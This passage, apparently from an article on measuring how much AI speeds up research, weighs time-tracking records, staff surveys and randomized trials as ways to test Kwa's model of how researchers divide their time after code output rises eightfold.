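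Records of how researchers use their time would be especially useful because they could test Kwa's model. In that model, an eightfold rise in code output implies that researchers now spend 17% of their time coding if code is a poor substitute for other work, and 83% if it is a good one. They would also show how much time researchers previously spent coding, the assumption that affects his result most. Chan and colleagues suggest automatic time-tracking software, though companies would have to deal with employees' privacy.

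Staff surveys are easier to run than trials, but people can badly misjudge their own speed, as developers did in METR's first trial. Trials are more reliable but more expensive, and researchers are increasingly unwilling to work without AI. A company could partly avoid that last problem by giving randomly chosen teams early access to a new model. This would measure how much the new model adds to the old one, which determines whether uplift is still growing.
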